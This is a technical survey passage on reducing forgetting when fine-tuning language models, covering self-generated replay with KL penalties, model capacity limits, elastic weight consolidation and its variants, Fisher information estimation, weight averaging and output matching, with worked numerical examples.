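Few companies that fine-tune a model have its original training data. But a language model is trained to imitate that data, so text sampled from the model should resemble it. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether such samples can replace the original data. They froze a copy of the model before new training began, sampled text from it, and used that text as the replay buffer.

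They compared two replay losses. One is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token of the replayed text. The other is the KL divergence between the frozen copy's predictions and those of the model in training. For text sampled from the frozen copy, the two are closely related. Writing $p_0$ for the frozen copy and $p_\theta$ for the model in training,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \parallel p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0} \left[ \log p_0(x) - \log p_\theta(x) \right]$$

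The first term inside the brackets doesn't depend on $\theta$, so training cannot change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the ordinary loss on a sampled text $x$. Both losses therefore push the model in the same direction on average.

The KL penalty is less noisy than the ordinary loss on sampled text. Suppose the frozen copy gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3 as the next word. A sampled text contains only one of them, and the ordinary loss pushes the model towards that word even if its predictions haven't changed. The KL penalty uses both probabilities and doesn't push the model as long as it still predicts 0.7 and 0.3.

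The first test trained a tiny model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Without replay, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. It forgot none of them when the training for each new task also replayed examples sampled from the model before that task began.

In a more realistic test, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. They made several passes over the mathematical text and stopped when the loss on held-out text began to rise. They set $\lambda$ to 10 to give heavy weight to preserving old predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning learned the mathematics well but made the model worse at predicting text like its pretraining data. The KL penalty led to the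 least forgetting, and the ordinary replay loss led to slightly more. The penalty worked about as well on the model's own samples as on real pretraining data.

LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning in this experiment. However, every method used the same low learning rate, and researchers usually give LoRA a higher one, so the result is weak evidence of how LoRA performs when properly tuned.

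Sampling is harder with an instruction-tuned model, which has learned to answer requests rather than write them. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins every text and let it continue. The model still produced text like its pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, an account of the Cinderella story and the opening lines of a Python program.

They then fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To measure forgetting, they averaged its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they compared the model's samples with the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's Verilog but lowered its scores on the knowledge tests. The KL penalty prevented almost all of that decline, whether it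 used the model's samples or the OLMo 3 data.

On the substitute data, the ordinary replay loss led to more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this loss forced the model to learn a second new kind of text on top of Verilog. The KL penalty avoids this because it only requires the model to make the same predictions about the text as before.

An experiment with answers to instructions supports the same conclusion. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) replayed the same prompts with two sets of answers, using the ordinary loss for both. Scores on five general tests fell by an average of 3.1 points when the answers came from the model itself and 7.5 points when they came from the dataset. One model lost as many as 18 points on MMLU with the dataset's answers. Replaying text from another source can still help, as the random texts in *GeRe* did, but it should be compared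 with a run without replay.

Marek and colleagues also examined the learning rate, using models with 6 million weights trained first on English and then on Spanish. They stopped every run at the same Spanish loss, so that all the models had learned the new language equally well. Lower learning rates during fine-tuning caused less forgetting, both with and without replay. Below a certain point, however, halving the rate only doubled the number of training steps.

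A high learning rate during the original pretraining also reduced later forgetting. Earlier work links high rates to flatter minima, where a step of a given size raises the loss less. Replay allowed a high learning rate during fine-tuning without much forgetting, which is more useful to someone starting from a finished model. The runs with replay therefore reached the target sooner, even though each step also processed some old text.

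### When the model has little room left

Replay works in the two-weight example because some setting of the weights makes both answers correct. Suppose the model had a single weight $w$ that multiplied the sum of its inputs. The old example, with input (1, 1) and answer 2, would need $w = 1$, while the new one, with input (1, 0) and answer 3, would need $w = 3$. With squared errors and $\lambda = 1$, training would settle at $w = 1.4$, giving 2.8 for the old example and 1.4 for the new one. A larger $\lambda$ would improve the old answer and worsen the new one, but no value would make both correct.

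Large networks can run into the same limit. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models typically store 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. A model with 6 million weights could then hold between 12 and 24 million bits, or at most 3 megabytes. If a model can hold $C$ bits, already stores $O$ bits and has to add $N$ bits that share nothing with what it knows, simple accounting gives

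$$\text{bits forgotten} \geq \max(0, \; O + N - C)$$

A model that can store 18 million bits and already uses 17 million must lose at least 2 million to learn 3 million more. In practice the amounts are less exact, because new material often overlaps with old and a model stores neither perfectly. But no replay method can get around the capacity limit, since it applies even to a model trained on everything at once.

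Marek and colleagues tested this with two models of 6 million weights, one pretrained on about 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. They then trained both on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined the balance between the two. In further runs with a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models often failed to reach the target Spanish loss within 100 passes through the data.

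None of the small models trained on English and Spanish together from the start, in various proportions and until they stopped improving, reached a low loss in both languages. This supports limited model capacity as the explanation, rather than long pretraining making a model harder to change. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, although adding replay helped much more than adding weights.

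Most of these models had at most 46 million weights. The experiments also used model size and pretraining loss as proxies for capacity and did not measure how much information the models held. It is therefore unclear how close current commercial models are to the limit. Companies train some smaller models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run, and those are the most likely to be near the limit. If every increase in $\lambda$ preserves old learning at the expense of new learning, using a larger model may work better than adding more replay.

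### Behaviour that the replayed text never evokes

A replay loss directly constrains only the model's behaviour on the replayed text. It affects other behaviour through shared weights. Shi and colleagues show how much this matters by keeping the penalty fixed and changing only the text. They trained three models, each with about 4 billion weights, on thousands of facts from technical documents or biomedical articles. The training answers were short, and the models began giving terse answers in general. On a test of following detailed instructions, the typical answer shrank from 190 words to 20.

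Without replay, scores on five general tests fell by an average of 28.1 points. Adding a KL penalty on text sampled from only the opening marker, as Marek and colleagues did, reduced the drop to 9.2 points. Applying the same penalty to the models' own answers to 9,600 general instructions reduced it to 2.4 points, with the same amount of replayed text and about the same success in learning the new facts. Text sampled from the opening marker resembles pretraining data and doesn't exercise the habit of answering users at length, so it protected that habit less well. All runs used the same training recipe, and only the sampling method came from Marek and colleagues.

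In Shi and colleagues' experiments without replay, MMLU scores fell by only 0.4 points on average, while scores on tests that required a written answer fell by 28 points or more. The researchers scored MMLU by the probability the model gave to each option, so the score could not show whether the model had become worse at writing full answers. Marek and colleagues may have missed similar damage in their Verilog experiment, because they measured forgetting in Llama on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests.

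Rare behaviour is harder still to protect. If a model shows some behaviour in one of every 10,000 samples, a buffer of 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of containing no example of it, and even a buffer of 10,000 has a 37% chance. If the buffer does contain an example, it makes up a tiny part of the average replay loss, so that loss barely rises when the model stops showing the behaviour.

The same problem arises when a model learns many separate facts. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models learn 100 sets of questions and answers in turn. Their version of replay generated 300 sequences before each new set. In two of the three datasets, the model had seen 9,900 question-answer pairs before the last set, so replay could cover about 3% of them if each sequence contained one pair. Across the three datasets, unprotected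 training left the model with 1.2% of everything it had learned, the best single method left it with 8.1%, and the best combination of replay with other methods left it with 34.9%.

Models refuse in response to harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to make a weapon, and text sampled from the opening marker rarely contains them. Shi and colleagues used general instructions covering instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation, but did not test whether these protected safety behaviour. To protect refusals through replay, a developer would have to add harmful requests to the buffer, along with harmless ones that resemble them. The developer would also have to choose the answers carefully. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* reports that replaying refusals the model did not write itself can make it refuse far more harmless requests than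 it originally did.

Self-generated replay also preserves only behaviour the frozen copy still has. If an earlier round of training weakened a behaviour, the samples will contain the weakened version, and replay will train the model to keep that version. Sampling each time from a copy saved before the first round avoids this for the original behaviour, but that copy lacks what the model has learned since.

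## Elastic weight consolidation and other penalties on weight change

A penalty on weight change needs no old text once the new training has begun. The developer saves the earlier weights and adds a term to the loss that grows as the new weights move away from them. The simplest version, the L2 penalty, treats every weight alike:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

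The penalty pulls each weight towards its earlier value in $\theta^*$, the anchor, with a force proportional to its distance from that value, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. Ordinary weight decay has a similar formula but pulls weights towards zero, so it does nothing to preserve what a model has learned.

A uniform penalty restricts changes to all weights equally, even those the old task barely uses. If it is strong enough to protect the weights the old task depends on, it also prevents the others from adapting to a new task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes more strongly for weights that mattered more to earlier learning.

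### Deriving EWC from Bayes' rule

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Suppose the model learned task A from data $D_A$ and now has to learn task B from data $D_B$. Bayes' rule, in the corrected form that Huszár (2017) gives in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, is

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B \mid D_A)$$

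The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed. The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so it doesn't affect training. The middle term, the probability of each setting of the weights given the data from task A, contains all the information needed about that task. It is the posterior from task A and serves as the prior for task B.

No one can compute that posterior exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution centred on the weights $\theta_A^*$ that training on task A reached. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, so the simplest description of the surroundings uses only the curvature $H$:

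$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \frac{1}{2} (\theta - \theta_A^*)^\top H \, (\theta - \theta_A^*) + \text{constant}$$

Computing $H$ directly is expensive. When the model fits the old data well, $H$ is close to $N_A F$, where $N_A$ is the number of old examples and $F$ is the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in its weights. (Huszár's version adds a small constant for weight decay.) The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight:

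$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A} \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_A^*}(y \mid x)} \left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2 \right]_{\theta = \theta_A^*}$$

To estimate it, one takes an old input $x$, draws an answer $y$ from the model's own predictions, and finds how fast the log probability of that answer changes with weight $i$. Squaring this rate and averaging it over many inputs and answers gives the weight's importance. The final loss is

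$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, (\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*)^2$$

If $L_B$ is an average over $N_B$ new examples, the derivation gives $\lambda = N_A / N_B$. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens and fine-tuned on 10 million, $\lambda$ would be a million. In practice, developers choose $\lambda$ by trial, partly to make up for errors in the approximation.

The Fisher information also connects EWC to output matching. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

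$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\theta^*} \parallel p_{\theta^* + \delta}) \approx \frac{1}{2} \, \delta^\top F \, \delta$$

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes an estimate of how much the predictions on old data have changed. The estimate uses the old data only once, before the new training, but becomes less reliable as the weights move away from their old values.

### A worked example with two weights

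Suppose training on the old task ended at the weights (1, 1), with importances 10 and 0.1. The new task works best at (3, 3), and its loss is half the squared distance from that point. For each weight, EWC with $\lambda = 1$ minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}(\theta_i - 3)^2 + \frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i - 1)^2$$

which gives $\theta_i = (3 + F_i)/(1 + F_i)$. The first weight ends at 13/11, or about 1.18, and the second at 3.1/1.1, or about 2.82. Here the old loss is exactly the quadratic that EWC assumes, so its rise is easy to compute:

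| Penalty | Final weights | New-task loss | Rise in old-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | 0 | 20.2 |
| Uniform, strength 1.8 | (1.71, 1.71) | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| EWC, strength 1 | (1.18, 2.82) | 1.67 | 0.33 |

The strength of the uniform penalty in the table is set to give the same new-task loss as EWC, but the uniform penalty does more than seven times as much damage to the old task. It moves both weights equally, and the old task is very sensitive to the first. EWC learns the new task mostly by changing the second weight, which has little effect on the old task.

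The model does not fully learn the new task under either penalty. Training reduces the new-task loss from 4 to 1.67, and a smaller $\lambda$ would reduce it further but raise the loss on the old task.

### What the diagonal leaves out

Keeping only the diagonal amounts to assuming that each weight matters independently of the others. Suppose instead that the old task depends only on the difference between the two weights, so that the full Fisher matrix is

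$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -5 \\ -5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A change of $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ then raises the old loss by $2.5\,(\delta_1 - \delta_2)^2$. Moving from (1, 1) to (3, 3) changes both weights by 2 and leaves the old loss unchanged, so the model could learn the new task perfectly without forgetting. But EWC uses only the diagonal entries, both 5, so it penalizes each weight's change separately. With $\lambda = 1$, it stops each weight at (3 + 5)/(1 + 5), or about 1.33, and the new-task loss falls only from 4 to 2.78.

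The diagonal penalty can also protect too little. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 would increase the old loss by 10, but the penalty for that change is only 5.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their estimate of which weights matter by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on the Atari game Breakout. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher information lowered the score less than noise spread evenly over all the weights, so the estimate identified important weights. They then confined the noise to changes that should have had no effect according to the Fisher information. This lowered the score as much as the noise concentrated on low-information weights. The method therefore underestimated the importance of some weights, which they considered its main limitation.

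### Shuffled digits and Atari games

The original experiments used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. Each task shuffled the pixels of every image in one fixed random order, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With plain training, accuracy on the first task fell as soon as training on the second began. A uniform penalty reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and retained the first, and error rates rose only modestly as more tasks followed. Earlier methods had achieved reasonable results on at most two such tasks.

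Kirkpatrick and colleagues also compared the Fisher information of different tasks to see whether they relied on the same weights. When the pixels were shuffled very differently between tasks, the network used largely separate weights in its early layers but shared the later ones, probably because the tasks had the same digits to name.

Networks trained without EWC on ten Atari games never learned to play more than one at a time, while networks with EWC learned several, though they scored lower than ten separate networks would have. Besides EWC, the agent had a few weights reserved for each game, a module that recognized which game it was playing, and a short-term replay buffer for each game. EWC began protecting a game only after 20 million frames of play.

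The results on digits have held up in part. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in a study with the same title as the original paper, and added a version with rotated digits. Networks trained with EWC again forgot less than those trained with the uniform penalty or plain training, but they learned later tasks slightly less well, and accuracy was lower than in the original paper. When networks trained for a fixed amount on each of ten shufflings, EWC was clearly better than plain training only on the first task. It helped more with rotated digits, which the networks forgot more easily.

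Very strong penalties sometimes made training diverge in the replication. With plain gradient descent, the penalty's part of each step multiplies a weight's distance from its anchor by $1 - \eta \lambda F_i$. If $\eta \lambda F_i$ exceeds 2, each step overshoots the anchor and leaves the weight farther from it than before. Raising $\lambda$ may therefore require lowering the learning rate $\eta$.

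### One penalty or several

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a second penalty for moving away from the weights the model had after the second task. Huszár showed that this counts the first task twice, because the first penalty had already pulled those weights towards the first task's solution.

For example, suppose a single weight is trained on three equally important tasks whose best values are 0, 3 and 6, and each task's loss is half the squared distance from its best value. Training on the first task moves the weight to 0. Training on the second with an EWC penalty moves it to 1.5, halfway between 0 and 3. Training on the third with separate penalties around 0 and 1.5 moves it to (0 + 1.5 + 6)/3 = 2.5. The best compromise between all three tasks is 3, so the result favours the first task.

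Huszár's correction keeps one penalty, anchored at the latest weights, and adds up the importances:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{1}{2} \sum_i S_i \, (\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{latest}})^2, \qquad S_i = \sum_k \lambda_k F_{k,i}$$

Here $S_i$ is the sum of weight $i$'s importances over all earlier tasks $k$, each multiplied by that task's strength. In the example, the penalty has strength 2 and is centered at 1.5, so the weight ends at (2 × 1.5 + 6)/3 = 3. The corrected method also needs only the latest weights and a running sum, so its storage does not grow with the number of tasks.

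The example is exact because its losses are quadratic. In a real network, the Fisher information measured for the first task describes the loss near that task's weights, and it may be wrong after the anchor has moved several times. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) warn in *Progress & Compress* that the network remembers older tasks less well after re-anchoring, because nothing keeps it near the weights it had when it learned them. A developer who cares most about the original behaviour may prefer to keep a separate penalty around the original weights and accept the bias that Huszár identified.

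Schwarz and colleagues built their own version, online EWC, on the single penalty. It reduces the old importances by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 each time a task is added:

$$F^*_k = \gamma F^*_{k-1} + F_k$$

Online EWC's penalty for the next task uses $\gamma F^*_k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first task's importances count for 35% of their original value during training on the eleventh. This gradual forgetting is deliberate, because accumulated penalties can leave a network too little freedom to learn. The method also rescales the Fisher information so that each task gets similar protection. For a safety behaviour that must never fade, the decay would have to exclude the importances that protect it.

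### Measuring importance in other ways

Two well-known alternatives keep the squared penalty but measure importance differently. In Synaptic Intelligence, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) proposed in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, a weight is important if its movement during the original training did much to reduce the loss. The algorithm multiplies each change in the weight by the gradient at that step and adds up the results:

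$$\omega_i = -\sum_t g_i(t) \, \Delta\theta_i(t), \qquad \Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{(\theta_i^{\text{end}} - \theta_i^{\text{start}})^2 + \xi}$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the weight's share of the fall in the loss, and $\Omega_i$ is its importance. The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero when a weight has hardly moved. If both weights in the worked example had started 2 units from the old optimum, their movements would have lowered the loss by 20 and 0.2. Dividing by the squared distance, 4, gives importances of 5 and 0.05. These are half the values EWC used, but Synaptic Intelligence omits EWC's factor of ½, so the two penalties are identical.

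In real training the match is looser, because random batches make the gradients noisy and usually inflate the estimates. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Memory Aware Synapses* that Synaptic Intelligence can also underrate a pretrained weight when a task relies on it without changing it much. The method has to run during the original training, so a company that downloads a finished model cannot use it to protect what the model already knows.

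Aljundi and colleagues' own method, Memory Aware Synapses, measures how much the model's output changes when a weight changes, whether or not the output is correct:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\partial \, \lVert f(x_n; \theta) \rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i} \right|$$

The sum runs over $N$ inputs, and $\lVert f(x_n; \theta) \rVert^2$ is the squared size of the output vector. The calculation needs no correct answers, so a developer can run it on unlabelled inputs from actual use. The importances then reflect what users ask of the model, and weights that matter only in situations that no longer arise are freed for new learning. A behaviour that users rarely trigger would also get little protection.

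On simple tasks the three measures largely agree. In *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods*, Kutalev (2022) computed them for a small network that learned ten shuffled versions of MNIST, and every pair had a correlation above 0.75 in every layer. But a fourth measure, the total signal passing through a connection, gives comparable protection against forgetting even though it correlated negatively with the others in the output layer. Success on shuffled MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a measure identifies the important weights.

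### Estimating the Fisher information

The original EWC paper didn't specify how to compute the Fisher information, and programmers have since computed it in several ways. Van de Ven (2025) compared five of them in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, split into five tasks of two classes each. This table gives each method's total training time and its final accuracy at the best penalty strength, averaged over 30 runs.

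| How the squared gradients are computed | Accuracy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| For every possible class, on all examples | 84.9% | 972 |
| For every possible class, on 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 |
| For one class drawn from the model's predictions | 83.8% | 817 |
| For the correct class only | 83.3% | 817 |
| For the correct class, after adding up each batch of 128 | 83.4% | 667 |
| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 |

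Van de Ven recommends the exact calculation, on fewer examples if necessary, but its advantage is small. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a gap of one or two points could be largely chance. By comparison, using EWC at all raises accuracy by about 14 points.

The bigger practical difference was in the penalty strength, $\lambda$, that each method needed. The version in the second-last row, common in popular software libraries, adds up the gradients in a batch before squaring them. Gradients of +1 and −1 then cancel to zero, whereas squaring them first gives an average of 1. On MNIST, the best $\lambda$ for this version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. A $\lambda$ from another paper can therefore be useless if the two implementations compute the Fisher information differently.

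The exact calculation is impractical for a language model because it requires a separate gradient for every possible next token, usually tens of thousands at each position in the text. Sampling one token from the model's predictions avoids this without biasing the estimate. To protect refusals, for instance, a developer could give the original model harmful requests, sample its responses, and compute the squared gradients for each response separately.

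It may be possible to skip the separate calculation of the Fisher information. Adam, the most widely used training algorithm, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient to adjust its step sizes. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, used this average in place of the Fisher information. In EWC on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, it gave a final accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 76.0% for the usual calculation. This required a new value of $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the penalty. Without one, accuracy was only 61.5%. Developers who release a model rarely release Adam's averages with it, so the shortcut mostly helps those who trained the model themselves.

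### When confident answers look unimportant

When the Fisher information is computed from correct answers alone, EWC gives less protection to the weights that produce the answers the model has learned better. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, traced this flaw to the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct answer's logit, which is $p - 1$ when the model gives that answer probability $p$. The square of this gradient is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.0001 at $p = 0.99$, which is 2,500 times smaller.

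Drawing answers from the model's predictions reduces the problem. The average square is then $p(1-p)$, or 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, which is a 25-fold drop instead of a 2,500-fold one. Some drop is inevitable because the loss is almost flat around a confident answer. The loss rises steeply only once the weights have moved far enough to overturn that answer, and curvature measured at the starting point does not capture this rise. A safety-trained model may well assign near-certain probability to the opening words of its refusals, so this flaw could affect the behaviour a developer most wants to keep.

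Errors in the old data make EWC's importance estimates worse. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) trained small networks on data in which 5% of the labels were wrong. The mislabeled examples accounted for 78% of the total importance, because the networks fitted them badly and their gradients were large. As a result, EWC mostly protected the weights involved in these poor fits.

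Liu and Chang reverse the sign of every logit while computing the importances, so that a confident correct answer looks like a confident mistake and produces a large gradient. They tested this on 100 classes of photographs, with 50 learned at the start and the rest in ten groups of five. Final accuracy over all the classes was 58.9% with the reversed logits, compared with 16.1% for online EWC, 13.7% for Memory Aware Synapses, 5.8% for EWC and 4.8% for Synaptic Intelligence.

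The gap may be this large partly because the baseline was weak. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries that van de Ven found to be summing gradients before squaring them. When Wiest compared the methods on a different set of images with a pretrained network, ordinary EWC reached 59.8% and the version with reversed logits reached 56.9%.

Wiest's alternative divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its output gradient, so that confident and uncertain examples count about equally:

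$$M = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{g_n g_n^\top}{\lVert r_n \rVert^2 + \tau}$$

Here $g_n$ is the gradient of example $n$'s loss with respect to the weights, $r_n$ is the gradient of the same loss with respect to the model's outputs, and $\tau$ is a small number that keeps the division stable. The diagonal of $M$ replaces the Fisher information. In the experiment with wrong labels, this cut the mislabeled examples' share of the importance from 78% to 5%. On the same set of images, in a test with all settings fixed in advance, it raised accuracy by 2.0 points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1).

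A weight's importance is averaged over the old data, so rare behaviour such as refusals has little effect on it, even when importance is measured perfectly. Replay has the same problem. A developer can avoid this by computing importances separately on refusals and giving them a larger $\lambda$ before adding them to the original set.

### EWC on language models

The most direct test of EWC in continued pretraining comes from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) trained every weight in the instruction-tuned, 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma2 on a tenth of the Lithuanian web text in the public CulturaX collection. They wanted the model to improve at Lithuanian without losing its knowledge or its English.

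The researchers did not have access to Google's training data, so they computed the Fisher information on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, using only the correct answers. They then trained the model six times, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 100, 1,000, a million, a billion and a trillion. They gave each resulting model seven tests in both languages, covering school science, reading comprehension, school maths, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and the resolution of ambiguous pronouns. Each run and its evaluation took about four hours on eight H100 processors.

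Without EWC, average accuracy dropped sharply, and the model often did worse than before even in Lithuanian, probably because ordinary web pages were poorer material than the original model's training data. With EWC at suitable strengths, the model kept its English performance on all seven tests, and on a few, such as maths, it sometimes scored slightly higher than the original. In Lithuanian, EWC improved results on all the tests except reading comprehension and truthfulness. The maths result is the clearest sign of protection, because the web text contained little mathematics and the model kept its mathematical ability only when $\lambda$ was above a million.

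Šliogeris and colleagues also measured fluency by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. As $\lambda$ rose, the model's perplexity on English questions and answers returned to its original level. To check its Lithuanian, they used a larger model known for good Lithuanian grammar to score its answers. The answers were fluent when $\lambda$ was below a billion and became less fluent above that. At a trillion, the model had learned so little from training that it behaved almost exactly as before, which is why it had forgotten little.

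The study shows that EWC can be applied to all the weights of a language model and that a wide range of penalty strengths is workable. It doesn't show that the Fisher information was responsible, because it didn't compare EWC with a uniform penalty, which might have done as well, or with a lower learning rate, which Marek and colleagues found to reduce forgetting without any penalty. The English MMLU score is also a poor test of protection, since the weight importances were computed from the same test. The results appear only as graphs, and none of the tests covers refusals.

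Wiest's experiments on Qwen2.5-3B compare versions of EWC. The model learned three kinds of task in turn: judging the stance of Chinese posts, classifying statements by central bankers and answering science questions. Forgetting was 11.4 points with plain training, 7.6 with EWC, 7.8 with reversed logits and 8.2 with Wiest's own rescaling. Reversing the logits, which had greatly reduced forgetting on photographs, did not help here. Adding a rule to the rescaled version that gave more weight to old examples unlike those already counted reduced forgetting to 0.5 points. Each of these figures comes from the best configuration found for that method. In a stricter evaluation on a slightly different set of tasks, with settings chosen on separate data, the rescaled version and ordinary EWC performed about equally.

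The main practical drawback of EWC is its memory use. It stores two extra values for every weight, the old weight and its importance. At 2 bytes each, these take 28 GB for a model with 7 billion weights, on top of 14 GB for the model itself and whatever the training algorithm stores. A uniform penalty needs only the old weights, or 14 GB extra. The choice of 2-byte format also matters, because importance is calculated from squared gradients, which can be tiny. Float16, a common format, rounds anything below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ to zero, so a gradient of 0.0001 would give an importance of zero unless the developer rescaled it first.

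### Averaging old and new weights after training

Developers can also correct a model after it has drifted. They train it on the new task without any penalty and then average the result with the earlier weights:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1 - \alpha) \, \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha \, \theta_{\text{new}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ restores the old model and $\alpha = 1$ keeps the new one. Changing $\lambda$ in EWC requires another training run, but trying another $\alpha$ takes only arithmetic and a new round of tests. The developer can therefore measure the old behaviour and the new skill at ten values of $\alpha$ and choose the best compromise, preferably confirming the choice on prompts that weren't used to make it.

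In the worked example, averaging (1, 1) and (3, 3) with $\alpha = 0.355$ gives (1.71, 1.71), the same point that the uniform penalty reached. Plain averaging shares that penalty's weakness, since it moves every weight by the same fraction. Fisher merging instead weights each model's value by its importance:

$$\hat{\theta}_i = \frac{\sum_m F_{m,i} \, \theta_{m,i}}{\sum_m F_{m,i}}$$

where $m$ runs over the models being merged. In the example, the new task has importance 1 for both weights. The first weight becomes (10 × 1 + 1 × 3)/11 = 1.18 and the second (0.1 × 1 + 1 × 3)/1.1 = 2.82, exactly where EWC ended.

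That agreement depends on quadratic losses, and neural network losses generally aren't quadratic. Suppose a model multiplies its input by $w_1 w_2$, and the correct multiplier is 4. The weights (1, 4) and (4, 1) are both correct, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), multiplies the input by 6.25. Averaging is safer when both models start from the same weights and haven't moved far, because they are then more likely to lie in the same valley of the loss. EWC avoids some of this risk because it still trains on the new task's loss while the penalty limits changes to the weights.

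Merging is used on large language models (the K2 Team combined five specialized copies, for example), but most of the detailed comparisons use smaller ones. Li and colleagues merged eight versions of T5, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, and found that weighting by importance gave clearly better average accuracy than plain averaging. For four versions of another language model, RoBERTa, they used a related method that also accounts for the original weights, and it was only slightly better than plain averaging. Computing the Fisher information for the T5 merge took about eight hours. Using the averages stored by the Adam optimizer instead worked even better and required almost no extra computation.

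Another of their experiments reset some weights to their original values. After fine-tuning the language model BERT-Large on each of nine datasets, they kept the half of the weight changes ranked most important by Fisher information and undid the rest. The models performed the new tasks better than when a random half was undone. All three experiments tested models on the tasks they had just been fine-tuned for, so the results show how much new learning survives merging or resetting, but not how much of the original behaviour comes back. A developer who averages weights to restore a refusal habit would have to test whether the habit had returned at each value of $\alpha$.

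## Keeping outputs close to the earlier model

Output matching penalizes changes in the model's predictions and leaves the weights free to change in any way that doesn't affect them.

### Why distance between weights can mislead

Suppose a model with two weights refuses a request whenever $100(w_1 - w_2)$ is positive, and earlier training left the weights at (1.01, 1). Moving them to (2.01, 2) doesn't change the model's behaviour. Moving them to (1, 1.01) covers a hundredth of that distance but makes the model comply. A uniform penalty on squared weight change would be 10,000 times as large for the first move as for the second, and so would EWC's penalty, since both weights have the same importance. A penalty on output change would be zero for the first move and positive for the second.

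Output penalties share a drawback with replay. They act directly only on the inputs used to compute them, while a weight penalty crudely restrains the model's behaviour on all inputs. Output penalties also need either recorded outputs or a frozen copy of the old model.

### Matching on new inputs or on stored ones

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, wanted to teach an image-recognition network new classes without its original training images. They first ran every new image through the original network and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old classes. They then added an output layer for the new classes, trained that layer alone, and finally trained the whole network with the loss

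$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) - \lambda \sum_i \tilde{p}_i^{\,*} \log \tilde{p}_i(\theta), \qquad \tilde{p}_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $p_i^*$ is the recorded probability of old class $i$ and $p_i(\theta)$ is the current one. The tilde marks a softening step that gives small probabilities more influence. With $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The matching term is the KL divergence between the softened predictions, apart from a constant.

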